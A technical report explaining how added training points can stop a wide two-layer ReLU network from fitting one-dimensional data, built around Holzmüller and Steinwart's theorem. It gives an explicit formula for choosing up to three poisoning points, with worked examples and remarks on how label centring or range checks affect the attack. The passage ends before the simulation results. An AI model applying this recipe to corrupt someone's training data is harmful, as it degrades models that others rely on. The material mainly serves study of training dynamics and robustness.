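# How a few added training points change the function a neural network learns

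## How a training set determines the function a network learns

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers from examples, so the network's output for a new input depends on which examples it was trained on. In a small training set, a few examples in the right places can change the output everywhere. Statisticians have studied this sensitivity since the 1960s and computer scientists since the 1980s. Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone adds such examples deliberately. Wide neural networks pose a further difficulty because many different functions fit their training data equally well. In *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020) showed that training can go badly wrong even on simple one-dimensional data. Their theorem implies that adding at most three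 points can stop a wide network from learning a curve.

### The network and its training

A data set is a list of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input together with the label that the network should output for it. When the inputs are single numbers, one can draw the learned function as a graph, and much of the theory stays with that case. A two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = c + w₁·relu(a₁x + b₁) + … + wₘ·relu(aₘx + bₘ),

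where relu(z) equals z for positive z and zero otherwise. Each relu term is a hidden unit, and their number m is the width. A unit is flat on one side of the input −bᵢ/aᵢ and sloped on the other, so f is a chain of straight segments that can bend only at these inputs, its kinks.

Training starts from random weights, the initialization. In Holzmüller and Steinwart's set-up c and every bᵢ start at zero, as they do by default in the software libraries TensorFlow and Keras, so all the kinks start at x = 0. The squared loss measures the misfit:

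L = (1/2n) · [(y₁ − f(x₁))² + … + (yₙ − f(xₙ))²].

Gradient descent computes how L changes with each weight (the gradient), subtracts the gradient times a step size h from the weights, and repeats. The weights stop changing at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. There, f may interpolate the data, meaning that it passes through every training point, or it may fit the data poorly. The learned function is the input-output map at the end of training. Different weights can give the same function. For example, doubling aᵢ and bᵢ and halving wᵢ leaves the function unchanged.

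### Five points, many fits

Suppose a training set has five clean data points, meaning points present before anyone adds or alters any: (−2, 2), (−1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). All of them lie on the graph of |x|, which a network with two hidden units can compute exactly as relu(x) + relu(−x). But 1 + relu(x − 1) + relu(−x − 1) also passes through all five points, so both networks have zero loss. The second function is flat between −1 and 1 and agrees with |x| elsewhere, so at x = 0 it outputs 1 where the first outputs 0. Three more hidden units can add a triangular bump of any height between −1 and 1, so the output at x = 0 can take any value without changing the loss.

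Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to pick certain functions among the many that fit the data equally well. One candidate rule is that training favours fits that bend little. *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch, 2023) measures bending by adding up the sizes of the changes in slope at all the kinks. The total is 2 for |x|, for the flat-bottomed function, and for every other convex function that passes through the five points and keeps the outer slopes of −1 and 1. A tent that lifts the value at zero to 3 has a total of 10. The rule therefore excludes the tent but doesn't choose between |x|, the flat-bottomed function and the convex functions between them.

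Park and colleagues then trained networks of width 200 on 30 points of |x|, none of them between −1 and 1. With a small initial scale of the weights and no penalty on their size, the learned function came close to |x|. A scale ten times larger often gave functions that were not convex. Adding a penalty on large weights made the fit closer to convex, and combining a large scale with a large penalty brought it nearer the flat bottom. The choice among four optimization methods mattered far less than the initial scale and the penalty. These results are experimental, whereas their theorem concerns the global minimum of a loss that includes the penalty, and gradient descent may not find that minimum.

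Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, proved a more precise result for very wide networks. Gradient descent with small steps ends within about 1/√m, where m is the network's width, of the function that fits the data while adding the least total squared curvature to the network's initial function. The theorem first subtracts a straight line from the data. The distribution of the initial weights determines how heavily curvature counts at each input. If that distribution is uniform and the initial function is zero, the result is the natural cubic spline. For the five points above, that spline equals 0.62 at x = 0.

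Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, traced the difference between smooth and angular fits to one quantity per unit, wᵢ² − aᵢ² − bᵢ², which stays constant when the training steps are infinitely small. If it is strongly negative, so that the first layer starts out much larger than the second, the kinks hardly move and the network produces a smooth spline. If it is strongly positive, the kinks move toward and gather at training inputs, especially those where the current error is large and opposite in sign to the errors nearby, as it is at an added point with a wrong label. The two accounts of angular fits do not quite agree. Kinks at the training inputs alone would give the flat bottom on the five points, with value 1 at zero, but Park and colleagues' small-scale runs came close to 0 there. The two set-ups differ in what they scale,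 and neither result is a general rule for small initializations.

### Three ways an added point acts

An added point is an input with its label, placed in the training set to change what the network learns. It can move the minimum of the loss, change the path training takes from the starting weights, or change which of several perfect fits training reaches. A network with one unit and one weight, f(x) = relu(ax), can show the first two effects.

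This small network cannot fit all five clean points. If a is positive, the network outputs zero for all negative inputs, and the best value is a = 1, which fits the right arm of |x| and leaves a loss of 0.5. If a is negative, the best value is a = −1, which fits the left arm and leaves a loss of 1.4. With small steps, the sign of the starting weight determines which of these two values training reaches. Similarly, in simulations with ten examples and fifty input dimensions, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) found that a single ReLU unit fit only a subset of the examples, and that different random starts gave different subsets.

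Adding one point (x, y) with x positive moves the right-hand minimum from 1 to (14 + xy)/(14 + x²), where 14 is the sum of the squares of the existing positive inputs. For example, the point (3, −3) moves it to 5/23, about 0.22. This result doesn't depend on the training procedure, since any sound method of minimising the squared loss from a positive start will reach the new lowest point on that side.

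An added point can change the path of training even when both minima stay where they are. With a step size of 0.5 and a starting weight of a = 1.5, training on the clean data takes the weight through 1.5, 0.8 and 1.08, and it settles at 1. Adding the correctly labelled point (4, 4) leaves the minima at 1 and −1 but makes the loss steeper on the right, so each step there overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. The weight now goes through 1.5, 0.25, 2.125 and −0.69 and settles at −1, so the network fits the left arm of |x| instead of the right. A step size below 0.4 would prevent this, but it would not prevent the effect of the point (3, −3). Holzmüller and Steinwart's result also depends on the path, since gradient descent can stop at a bad fit although much better ones exist.

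The third way needs a network wide enough to fit all the points. If we add (0, 1) to the five points, the flat-bottomed function still fits perfectly but |x| no longer does. If we add (0, 0) instead, only |x| still fits perfectly of the two. The lowest attainable loss is zero before and after, so checking the training error would not reveal the change. In practice, an added point often changes the function in more than one of these ways at once.

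### What an added point is not

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters after training, usually by a small amount, so that the network gives a wrong output. The learned function stays the same. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes *poisoning*, which instead changes the training set and leaves the test inputs alone.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU classifiers, in which the sign of the output gives the class. Gradient descent on the losses common in classification has an implicit bias towards a large margin, which for these networks means that the output has the right sign at every training point and is large relative to the size of the weights. A large margin in this sense does not guarantee that the training points lie far from the decision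 boundary, where the output changes sign. The paper considers about d nearly perpendicular inputs of length √d, where d is the input dimension and both classes are well represented. It shows that some network classifies all of these inputs correctly and tolerates changes to them of order √d, but that training that reaches zero loss ends at a network where a change of constant size flips the predicted class of every example. That change is a multiple of the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so the training set alone determines the direction in which the trained network is weak.

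Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer generates altered inputs during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Similar terms have other meanings. Some authors call an added point an "adversarial training sample". *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) uses "adversarial training points" for the inputs at which a given classifier's loss is highest, which, according to the paper, help a learner recover that classifier from few examples.

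Many backdoors enter through the training data, but they change the network's behavior only when a trigger is present, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. An added point, as this report uses the term, changes the learned function on ordinary inputs.

In the standard model of ordinary label noise, each label flips independently with some probability below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classes this noise as benign because it affects all examples in the same way. Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, gave an efficient algorithm that learns a certain class of logical formulas at any noise rate below one half. Learners can tolerate far less noise when an adversary chooses the errors. If a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples is malicious, no learner can get its error down to ε for any nontrivial class of rules, however large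 the sample. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* describes this bound as well known. For a target error of 5 per cent, the limit is about 4.8 per cent malicious examples.

### What the attacker may do

A claim about the effect of added points is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker is allowed to do. The attacker's budget is the number k of points added to n clean ones, or their share of the resulting set, k/(n + k). A single added point is a sixth of the set when added to the five above, but only about 1 per cent when added to a hundred. In some threat models, the attacker can also alter or delete clean points.

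Limits on inputs and labels matter just as much. In the one-unit example, if both must lie between −3 and 3, a single added point can lower the right-hand slope only to 0.22, but two copies of (3, −3) remove the right-hand minimum. Without a limit on labels, one point at (2, −7) is enough to remove it. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, likewise had to bound the inputs for some classifiers, because the error their attacker tries to maximize had no maximum.

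The third condition is that the attacker knows enough about how the network is trained. The point (4, 4) works only if the training step is large enough, so whoever places it must know the step size and something about the initialization. Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows both the learning algorithm and the clean data. They call knowledge of the clean data generally unrealistic but defend the assumption as a worst case; a real attacker could use a similar data set instead. A guarantee for the defender should assume an attacker who knows a lot, but the same assumption makes a demonstrated attack less convincing.

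### Early history

Statisticians studied the problem first. As Davies and Gather (2005) recount, Hampel introduced the breakdown point in 1968 and 1971, and Donoho and Huber gave a simplified version for finite samples in the early 1980s. *Breakdown value* (Hubert and Debruyne, 2009) describes it as roughly the smallest fraction of bad observations that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Changing one value can move an average by any amount, but the median of three or more numbers does not change if the largest of them grows. In computer science, Valiant proposed a model of malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li developed it in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, journal version 1993). Their adversary has unlimited computing power and sees the whole history of the learner's computation, and they gave general methods for bounding the error rate that any algorithm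 can tolerate. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues ran experiments on the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary so as to keep a wide margin between two classes. They trained it on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. Adding one image, with a fixed wrong label and pixels tuned to do the most damage, raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent, well above the effect of flipping one label at random. Those figures came from illustrative runs, and the results varied a good deal when they repeated the experiment on other random samples. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem with no bad local minima, so the added image could raise the error only by moving the optimum.

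## Three added points that stop a network from learning a curve

Training a ReLU network, by contrast, is not a convex problem. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2022) describe a class of one-dimensional data sets on which gradient descent ends at a poor fit with probability approaching one as the network gets wider. On such a data set, the learned function is one straight line over all the negative training inputs and another over all the positive ones, however long training lasts. Adding at most three points can bring any one-dimensional data set without an input at zero into this class.

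The paper's main purpose is to prove that this way of training a two-layer network is not universally consistent, which means that for some data distributions its error does not approach the lowest possible error as the sample grows. The added points appear only in a short remark, which applies the theorem to a fixed data set, and in a lemma in the appendix. Holzmüller (2019) had already proved an earlier version of the theorem in his master's thesis, *Convergence Analysis of Neural Networks*. Others had shown before him that such poor local minima exist, and he showed that gradient descent ends in them and how likely that is.

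### What the theorem guarantees

A data set meets the intercept condition if the least-squares line fitted to its points with positive inputs and the one fitted to its points with negative inputs both pass through the origin. Corollary 12 of the paper covers every fixed data set that meets this condition, has no input at zero and has at least two distinct inputs on each side of zero. The smallest such set has four points.

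Training starts from a widely used initialization that He and colleagues proposed in 2015. Besides setting the biases bᵢ and c to zero, it draws the aᵢ and wᵢ as independent normal variables with variances 2 and 2/m. Write r for the distance from zero to the nearest training input and fₜ for the network's function after t steps of gradient descent. For every g between 0 and 1/2 there are positive constants C and s such that, for every width m and every step size h up to s/m,

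P(fₜ is a straight line on (−∞, −r] and on [r, ∞) for all t = 0, 1, 2, …) ≥ 1 − C·m^(−g).

The data set is fixed, so the probability refers only to the random starting weights. The function fₜ may bend between −r and r, but no training point lies there. Therefore, fₜ always agrees on the training inputs with some half-sided affine function, which is one straight line for negative inputs and another for positive inputs.

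This puts a floor under the loss. No line can fit the points on one side better than their least-squares line, so the loss never drops below the loss of the two least-squares lines taken together. When both lines pass through the origin, the floor for n points is

(1/2n) · [Σy² − (Σxy)²/Σx²], added up over the two sides,

where each sum runs over the points on one side. According to the paper, the network converges to these two lines. Stopping early does not help, since the guarantee holds at every step.

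A floor of zero is harmless. For example, the five points on the graph of |x| from the previous section meet all the conditions without any added points. The least-squares lines, −x on the left and x on the right, fit the data exactly, so the guarantee implies only that a wide network will probably stay straight on each side of zero, as it should. Problems arise when fitting the data requires a bend at some input other than zero.

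The corollary follows from Theorem 10, which replaces the fixed conditions with limits that may change with the width. The nearest input must be at least K·m^(−α) from zero, and the two intercepts can be at most K·m^(β−1) in size, where K is a constant, α and β are zero or positive, and α + β + g is less than 1/2. The slopes of the two lines must stay bounded. The inputs on each side must not bunch together at a single value or spread out without limit, and neither side may hold a vanishing share of the data. Under these conditions, the theorem bounds how far every weight can move during training. If the intercepts are zero, each aᵢ and bᵢ changes by at most about m^(−3/2) and each wᵢ and c by at most about 1/m, apart from constants and an arbitrarily small correction to the exponents. The changes are this small because the slopes adjust quickly, which soon removes most of the error that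 could move the kinks. As a result, the kinks never get from zero to a training input.

### How to choose the added points

Most data sets do not meet the intercept condition, but Lemma J.1 of the paper shows that any clean data set with at least one point and no input at zero can be made to meet it by adding three points.

If all the clean inputs lie on one side of zero, the first added point goes on the other side, at any input and with any label. Only one side can be empty, so this step takes at most one point.

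We then consider the positive side alone and add a point with input x′ = 1 + max x, one unit beyond the largest input on that side. Since x′ differs from every other input there, the side now has at least two distinct inputs and a unique least-squares line. We only have to choose the label y′.

The least-squares line px + q minimizes the sum of (y − px − q)² over the points on the side. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to q and p are zero, which gives two equations:

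Σ(y − px − q) = 0 and Σx(y − px − q) = 0.

If q = 0, these become Σy = pΣx and Σxy = pΣx². Both can hold with the same slope p only if

Σy/Σx = Σxy/Σx²,

with the added point included in all four sums. Conversely, if the two ratios are equal, their common value is the slope of a line through the origin that solves both equations, and since the least-squares line is unique, this is the line.

Now separate the added point from the rest. Let X, Q, Y and Z stand for Σx, Σx², Σy and Σxy over the points that were on the side before. The condition becomes

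(Y + y′)/(X + x′) = (Z + x′y′)/(Q + x′²),

and solving it for the label gives

y′ = [Y(Q + x′²) − Z(X + x′)] / (x′X − Q).

The denominator equals the sum of x(x′ − x) over the earlier points. Every term in that sum is positive because x′ is larger than every other input, so the denominator is never zero and exactly one label works. Holzmüller and Steinwart instead prove by contradiction that such a label exists, without giving its value.

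The same formula works for the negative side if we change the sign of every input before applying it, then change the sign of the new input back. This makes at most three added points in total, one to populate an empty side and one on each side to correct the intercept.

Suppose the clean data are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0), all on the right. One can add (−1, 0) to put data on the left side and (−2, 0) to give that side a second input. The formula gives (4, 1) for the right side. The paper notes that analogous results hold for data on one side only, which suggests that (4, 1) alone would be enough here.

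The formula for the label uses four sums and the largest input on each side. It doesn't depend on the network's width, starting weights or number of training steps, but it does assume that the developer minimizes the squared loss, starts all the biases at zero and takes small enough steps.

### A worked example with eight points

Take six clean points that form a peak on each side of zero: (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 0) and their mirror images (−1, 0), (−2, 1), (−3, 0). On the right, X = 6, Q = 14, Y = 1 and Z = 2. The new input is x′ = 4, and its label is

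y′ = [1·(14 + 16) − 2·(6 + 4)] / (4·6 − 14) = 10/10 = 1.

By symmetry, the added points are (4, 1) and (−4, 1). Both sides already have points, so two additions are enough. Neither stands out, because its label already occurs in the clean data and its input continues the regular spacing.

With (4, 1) included, the sums on the right are Σx = 10, Σx² = 30, Σy = 2 and Σxy = 6. The ratios Σy/Σx and Σxy/Σx² both equal 0.2, so the least-squares line is 0.2x on the right and −0.2x on the left. Together the two lines form 0.2|x|. Its errors at inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.2, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.2, and their squares sum to 0.8. Doubling this for the two sides and dividing by 16, twice the number of points, gives a loss of 0.1.

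The eight points do not force this loss on the network. The function

relu(x − 1) − 2·relu(x − 2) + 2·relu(x − 3) + relu(−x − 1) − 2·relu(−x − 2) + 2·relu(−x − 3)

passes through all of them, and it takes only six hidden units. A wider network can compute the same function by setting the output weights of its remaining units to zero. Training doesn't find it, because it needs kinks at ±1, ±2 and ±3, and with high probability in a wide network no kink gets that far from zero.

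On the clean points, the network's output ends up close to 0.4 at the inputs ±2, where the label is 1, and close to 0.6 at ±3, where the label is 0, so it ranks these inputs in the wrong order. Its loss on the six clean points alone is about 0.127, which is worse than the 0.111 a constant output of 1/3 would give.

The theorem does not show that training would have succeeded without the two added points. On the clean data, the least-squares line on each side is flat at a height of 1/3, so the intercept condition fails and the theorem guarantees neither success nor failure. Training might still have failed. In simulations with small non-zero intercepts, Holzmüller and Steinwart found that kinks seldom reached a training input in networks of small width, much as when the intercepts were zero. Adding the points makes failure provable, but showing that they cause it in a given case would require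 running the same training on the clean data for comparison.

### The six points in the paper

The paper's own example, Example 15, has six points: (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). Holzmüller and Steinwart present them as a finished data set, but the lemma produces exactly this set from the four points (1, 1), (2, −2), (−1, −1) and (−2, 2). On the right, these have X = 3, Q = 5, Y = −1 and Z = −3. With x′ = 3, the formula gives

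y′ = [−1·(5 + 9) + 3·(3 + 3)] / (3·3 − 5) = 4/4 = 1,

which is the point (3, 1). The left side is the right side with both signs reversed, so its added point is (−3, −1).

On each side of the six-point set, the labels add up to zero, and so do the products of input and label. The best line on each side is therefore y = 0. The squared labels on each side are 1, 4 and 1, so Holzmüller calculates that the lowest loss a line on each side can give is (6 + 6)/12 = 1. He shows that the probability that the loss ever falls below 1 shrinks at least as fast as m^(−g), for any g below 1/2. In one of his training runs on these points, with 16 hidden units, the function had flattened onto y = 0 after 20,000 steps, while the kinks stayed close to zero.

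A network can fit these points perfectly too. A lemma in the thesis shows that n − 1 hidden units are enough to fit any n points with distinct inputs. The construction puts a kink at every input except the last and sets the output weights so that the function follows a straight line between neighbouring points. The six points therefore need at most five units, and the slopes from left to right are 3, −3, 1, −3 and 3.

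The contrast with the four original points alone is sharper than in the eight-point example. Those four points lie exactly on two lines, −3x + 4 on the right and −3x − 4 on the left. A network can join the lines with a segment between −1 and 1, so a function that is straight over each half of the data can reach zero loss. Adding two points raises the lowest loss of any such function from 0 to 1. The network's output on the four original points, whose labels are 1, −2, −1 and 2, then goes to zero, and the loss on those points is 1.25.

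### Which clean data the added points can spoil

Holzmüller and Steinwart say that the added points hinder training if the best possible predictor is not half-sided affine. This applies to the data set with the added points in it, and the clean data can be much simpler than a curve. Suppose that all six clean labels are 1, at the inputs ±1, ±2 and ±3. A network can fit these points without any hidden units, by setting c = 1 and every output weight to zero. The formula gives the label

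y′ = [3·(14 + 16) − 6·(6 + 4)] / (4·6 − 14) = 30/10 = 3

at the input 4, and by symmetry the same label at −4. The best half-lines through the eight points form 0.6|x|, with a loss of 0.15. A wide network therefore probably ends near 0.6 at the inputs ±1 and near 1.8 at ±3, although every clean label is 1. An exact fit to all eight points would need just two hidden units, since 1 + 2·relu(x − 3) + 2·relu(−x − 3) passes through all of them.

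Points chosen using the lemma do no harm if the clean points on each side already lie on a line through the origin, because the formula then places the added point on the same line and the floor stays at zero. A side with a single clean point always meets this condition. In every other case the floor is positive, because a floor of zero would require all the points on each side, clean and added, to lie on one line through the origin. With these particular additions, the floor therefore stays at zero for the |x| data but becomes positive for a nonzero constant function.

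Subtracting the average label before training, which is common, can break the construction. In the eight-point set, this lowers the labels by 0.5, so both intercepts become −0.5 and the condition no longer holds. The six-point set in the paper is unaffected because its labels and inputs both average zero. Holzmüller allowed for data on both sides of zero so that the result would cover centred data, although this made the proof longer. An attacker who expects the labels to be centred would have to choose added labels that still meet the condition after the shift.

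### Why the data set has to be small

The number of points that the lemma adds never exceeds three, however large the clean data set is, but the labels grow with it. The following calculation is not in the paper; it applies the formula for y′ to repeated data. Take N copies of the six clean points with the two peaks, and again add one point on each side at ±4. The sums on the right are now X = 6N, Q = 14N, Y = N and Z = 2N, and the required label is

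y′ = [N(14N + 16) − 2N(6N + 4)] / (24N − 14N) = (N + 4)/5.

| Copies N | Clean points | Label of each added point | Distance of each added point from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 100 | 600 | 20.8 | 20 |

The clean labels are all 0 or 1, so an added label of 1 does not stand out in the set of six. But a label of 20.8 added to 600 clean points is an outlier that a simple check on the range of the labels would catch.

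The two least-squares equations explain the growth. On each side, the errors of the fitted line must add up to zero, and so must the errors multiplied by their inputs. The clean points' errors from a line through the origin do not cancel, so the added point's error must make up the difference. With N copies, that difference is N times as large. The fitted slope is 0.2 and the loss on the clean points is about 0.127 for every N. The damage to the clean points is therefore the same in a large set as in a small one, but the large set requires an added label much farther from the others.

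An attacker can use less extreme labels by making the added inputs more extreme. For N = 100, moving the added inputs out to ±16.5 lowers the required label from 20.8 to about 5.2, the minimum for inputs beyond the clean ones. But an input of 16.5 is itself an outlier when the clean inputs end at 3. For large N, even the inputs that minimize the required label must grow in proportion to √N, and so must the labels.

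The size of the data set matters even more if every label has to lie between 0 and 1, as the clean ones do. One added point per side can then satisfy the intercept condition only when N = 1, and only at the inputs ±4 with the label 1. With two copies of the clean data, the smallest positive label that works is already about 1.17. Adding N copies of (4, 1) and (−4, 1) would avoid large labels, but the added points would then make up a quarter of the whole data set.

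The same reasoning applies when the data are samples from a fixed distribution with bounded inputs rather than exact copies of a small set. If the least-squares line for one side of the distribution misses the origin, the required label grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. If the line passes through the origin, the intercept condition nearly holds without any added points. The added point then only has to correct random variation, so its label must grow like the square root of the sample size.

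### What greater width changes

Holzmüller and Steinwart point out that an attack with added points becomes more likely to succeed as the network gets wider, even though a wider network has more units that could bend the function. The bound on the probability that the function bends somewhere in the data is C·m^(−g), where m is the width, so it falls as m grows. With g = 0.49, increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 units makes the bound about 9.5 times smaller. The limits on how far the weights can move also tighten with the width, so the kinks tend to stay even closer to zero.

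This result concerns large widths. The theorem proves that the constant C exists but does not give its value, which depends on the data set and on g. At a modest width, C·m^(−g) may exceed one, and the bound then gives no information. Analyzing a particular network requires simulation or a calculation with its actual starting weights.

The permitted step size shrinks as the network widens. Besides the general limit s/m, the paper gives a sharper one that can be computed from the data and the starting weights. For the six-point set, this limit is about 0.4/m, or 0.004 for a network with 100 hidden units. It is not unusually strict, because the errors follow a nearly linear recursion early in training, and steps more than twice as large as the computed limit would make that recursion diverge.

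Greater width also leaves less room for error in the added labels. In the eight-point example, raising the label of (4, 1) lowers the intercept on the right by half as much, so a label of 1.02 instead of 1 gives an intercept of −0.01. Theorem 10 holds for intercepts of order 1/m, and for somewhat larger ones with a weaker bound on the probability, but no fixed non-zero intercept is small enough at every width. In the paper's simulations on the six-point set, with all labels shifted by a small constant, kinks began to reach training inputs more often once the width was large compared with one divided by the shift. Greater width makes failure more certain when the intercepts are exactly zero, but it can let kinks reach training inputs when an added label is only approximately right.

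## Why the network stays stuck, and what this depends on

A network that starts with zero biases can bend among the training points only if some of its kinks move there from x = 0. The kink of unit i is at −bᵢ/aᵢ, so it moves far only if the unit's bias becomes large compared with its aᵢ. The proof of the theorem therefore has to bound how much training changes the biases. This bound depends on the fact that gradient descent corrects slopes much faster than intercepts in a wide network.

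### Four numbers in place of all the weights

As long as no kink has reached a training input, each hidden unit is active for all the inputs on one side of zero and outputs zero for all those on the other. Units with positive aᵢ produce the line on the right, and units with negative aᵢ produce the line on the left. The line on the right has slope p₊ and intercept q₊, where

p₊ = Σwᵢaᵢ and q₊ = c + Σwᵢbᵢ,

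with both sums running over the units with positive aᵢ. The left side has a slope p₋ and an intercept q₋ of the same form. The outputs at the training inputs, and therefore the loss, depend only on these four numbers, however many hidden units there are.

Let S₊ be the sum of the errors y − f(x) over the points on the right, divided by n, and let R₊ be the sum of the errors multiplied by their inputs, also divided by n. One step of gradient descent adds the following amounts to the weights of a unit with positive aᵢ:

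- to aᵢ: h·R₊·wᵢ
- to bᵢ: h·S₊·wᵢ
- to wᵢ: h·(R₊·aᵢ + S₊·bᵢ)

It also adds h·(S₊ + S₋) to c. A hidden bias on the right therefore moves only if the errors there don't sum to zero. On the least-squares line, the errors and the errors multiplied by their inputs both sum to zero, so S₊ and R₊ are zero. If the same holds on the left, every weight stops moving, even if the individual errors are large. The network ends up at this stationary point.

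### Fast slopes and slow intercepts

At the start all the biases are zero, and one step changes the slope p₊ by about h·R₊·(Σaᵢ² + Σwᵢ²), where the sums run over the units with positive aᵢ, about half of the m units. Since aᵢ has variance 2 and wᵢ has variance 2/m, the first sum is about m and the second about 1. The same step changes the intercept q₊ by about h·(2S₊ + S₋), with no factor of m. This is because changing the output weights has no effect on the intercept while the hidden biases are zero. Only the constant c and the hidden biases can change it, and the hidden biases affect the output only through the small weights wᵢ.

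Holzmüller and Steinwart collect the differences between the network's two slopes and two intercepts and those of the least-squares lines in a vector v with four entries. They show that it follows the recursion

vₜ₊₁ = (I − h·A·M)·vₜ.

Here I is the identity matrix, M contains averages of 1, x and x² over the two sides of the data, and A contains sums such as Σaᵢ² and Σwᵢ² from the current weights. Each eigenvalue λ of AM has a direction in which one step multiplies the error by 1 − hλ, so a large eigenvalue means fast correction. With high probability, two of the eigenvalues grow in proportion to the width m, and the other two stay the same size.

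The paper's six-point set has labels −1, 2, −1 on the left and 1, −2, 1 on the right. If m = 100 and the sums in A take their expected values, the two large eigenvalues are about 236 and the small ones are about 0.21 and 0.07. The largest step size the proof allows is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, or about 0.0042. At that step size, one step removes nearly all of the fast error, but the slowest error takes about 2,300 steps to halve. At width 10,000, it takes about 230,000 steps.

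The fast directions are almost entirely slope errors. A slow direction combines an intercept error with the slope that best compensates for it. A network can therefore have good slopes for its current intercepts after a few steps and still need thousands more to correct the intercepts.

### Why the kinks hardly move

The network's intercepts start at zero. Under the intercept condition, the least-squares lines also have zero intercepts, so the starting error lies almost entirely in the fast directions.

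Suppose the slope on the right starts 1 too large in the six-point example at width 100. The errors on the right then add up to −6, so S₊ is −1, which pushes the hidden biases. But the slope error disappears after about one step of size 0.0042, so a unit with a typical output weight of 0.14 changes its bias by only about 0.0006. If its aᵢ has the typical size of 1.4, its kink moves by about 0.0004, while the nearest training input is 1 away. In the slow phase that follows, the network only has to undo the small intercept error that this brief push created.

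For general widths, the slope error lasts for a time of order 1/m, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The total push on the hidden biases, h·|S₊| summed over training, is therefore also of order 1/m. Each bias changes by this total multiplied by its output weight, whose size is about m^(−1/2), so the change is of order m^(−3/2).

Such a small change can move a unit's kink far only if the unit's aᵢ is nearly zero, because the kink's position depends on dividing by aᵢ. For the kink to reach a training input a fixed distance away, aᵢ must be of order m^(−3/2) or smaller. The probability that a single unit starts with such a small aᵢ is of order m^(−3/2), so the probability that at least one of m units does is of order m^(−1/2). This explains why the theorem's result holds with probability 1 − C·m^(−g) for every g below 1/2.

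The recursion holds only while no kink reaches the data, so the proof has to show that none does without assuming it. Holzmüller and Steinwart first analyze a modified loss in which each unit keeps its initial state, active or inactive, at each training input. They show by induction over the training steps that the weights stay close to their starting values under this loss. They stay close enough that no unit would have changed state, so gradient descent on the real loss takes exactly the same steps. The proof also covers the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs.

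If a least-squares line has a nonzero intercept q, the slow error starts at size q rather than 1/m. The biases then move by about q/√m, and a wide network has many units with an aᵢ that small. The intercept condition therefore removes the only kind of error that lasts long enough to move the network's kinks.

### Lazy training and a kernel of rank four

The network's weights end close to where they started, and the network behaves almost like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) studied this regime, which they call lazy training. The fit is bad here because the linear approximation lacks the freedom to pass through all the training points. Lazy training alone does not imply a bad fit, since a linear approximation with enough freedom can pass through them all.

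The neural tangent kernel makes this precise. For n training points it is an n × n matrix K whose entry for points i and j tells how much a small training step on the error at one changes the output at the other. If ē is the list of the n errors and the steps are infinitely small, the errors follow

dē/dt = −(1/n)·K·ē.

Training does not change any pattern of errors that the kernel K maps to zero. In the one-dimensional network with zero starting biases, K equals X·A·Xᵀ, where X has only four columns, one for each slope and one for each intercept. K therefore has rank four at any width and for any number of points, as long as no kink reaches the data. With six points, training cannot reduce two independent patterns of error. One is (1, −2, 1) on the right and zero on the left, and the other is the same pattern on the left and zero on the right.

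The labels in the six-point set consist entirely of these two patterns. Gradient descent removes any slopes the random starting weights produced and leaves the errors equal to the labels. In the eight-point example with two peaks, the network learns the part of the label pattern that is a slope of 0.2 on each side, and the rest stays as error.

### Data sampled from a distribution

The inconsistency theorem applies the same argument to random samples. It covers distributions for which the least-squares line on each side passes through the origin and the best predictor is not half-sided affine. In the simplest case, no inputs fall within some fixed distance of zero. Suppose the width m grows with the sample size n, but more slowly than n^(1−ε) for some ε > 0, and the step size shrinks faster than 1/m. Holzmüller and Steinwart prove that the learned function's expected error then does not approach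 the lowest possible error as n grows, whatever rule the developer uses to stop training. The growing networks could approximate the best predictor better and better, but gradient descent does not find these approximations.

The limit on the width comes from sampling error. Even if a distribution's least-squares lines pass through the origin, the lines fitted to a sample of n points miss it by about 1/√n. The main theorem applies only when the intercepts are at most a size just below 1/√m, where m is the width, so m must stay somewhat below n. With 10,000 samples, for example, the intercepts are around 0.01, and the theorem stops applying as the width nears 10,000.

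A network with many hidden units can therefore still fail on sampled data, but the theorem for samples does not cover networks with more hidden units than training points. The corollary for a fixed data set does cover them, because the intercepts there are exactly zero. Choosing the added points with the formula for y′ makes the intercepts exactly zero, which almost never happens with random data.

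The paper also allows a few inputs near zero. Suppose the probability that an input lies within distance u of zero shrinks like u^η, with η above 4. The result then holds for widths that grow like n^γ, with γ between 2/η and 1 − 2/η. This range is empty at η = 4, and at η = 8 it allows widths between n^(1/4) and n^(3/4).

### How often kinks escape in simulations

To see whether kinks also stay in place at realistic widths, Holzmüller and Steinwart trained 10,000 networks for each setting. Each network of width m received m² samples, drawn with equal probability from the points of the six-point set. The sampled intercepts were therefore of order 1/m, which the theorem allows. For each network, they recorded whether any kink left the interval from −1 to 1.

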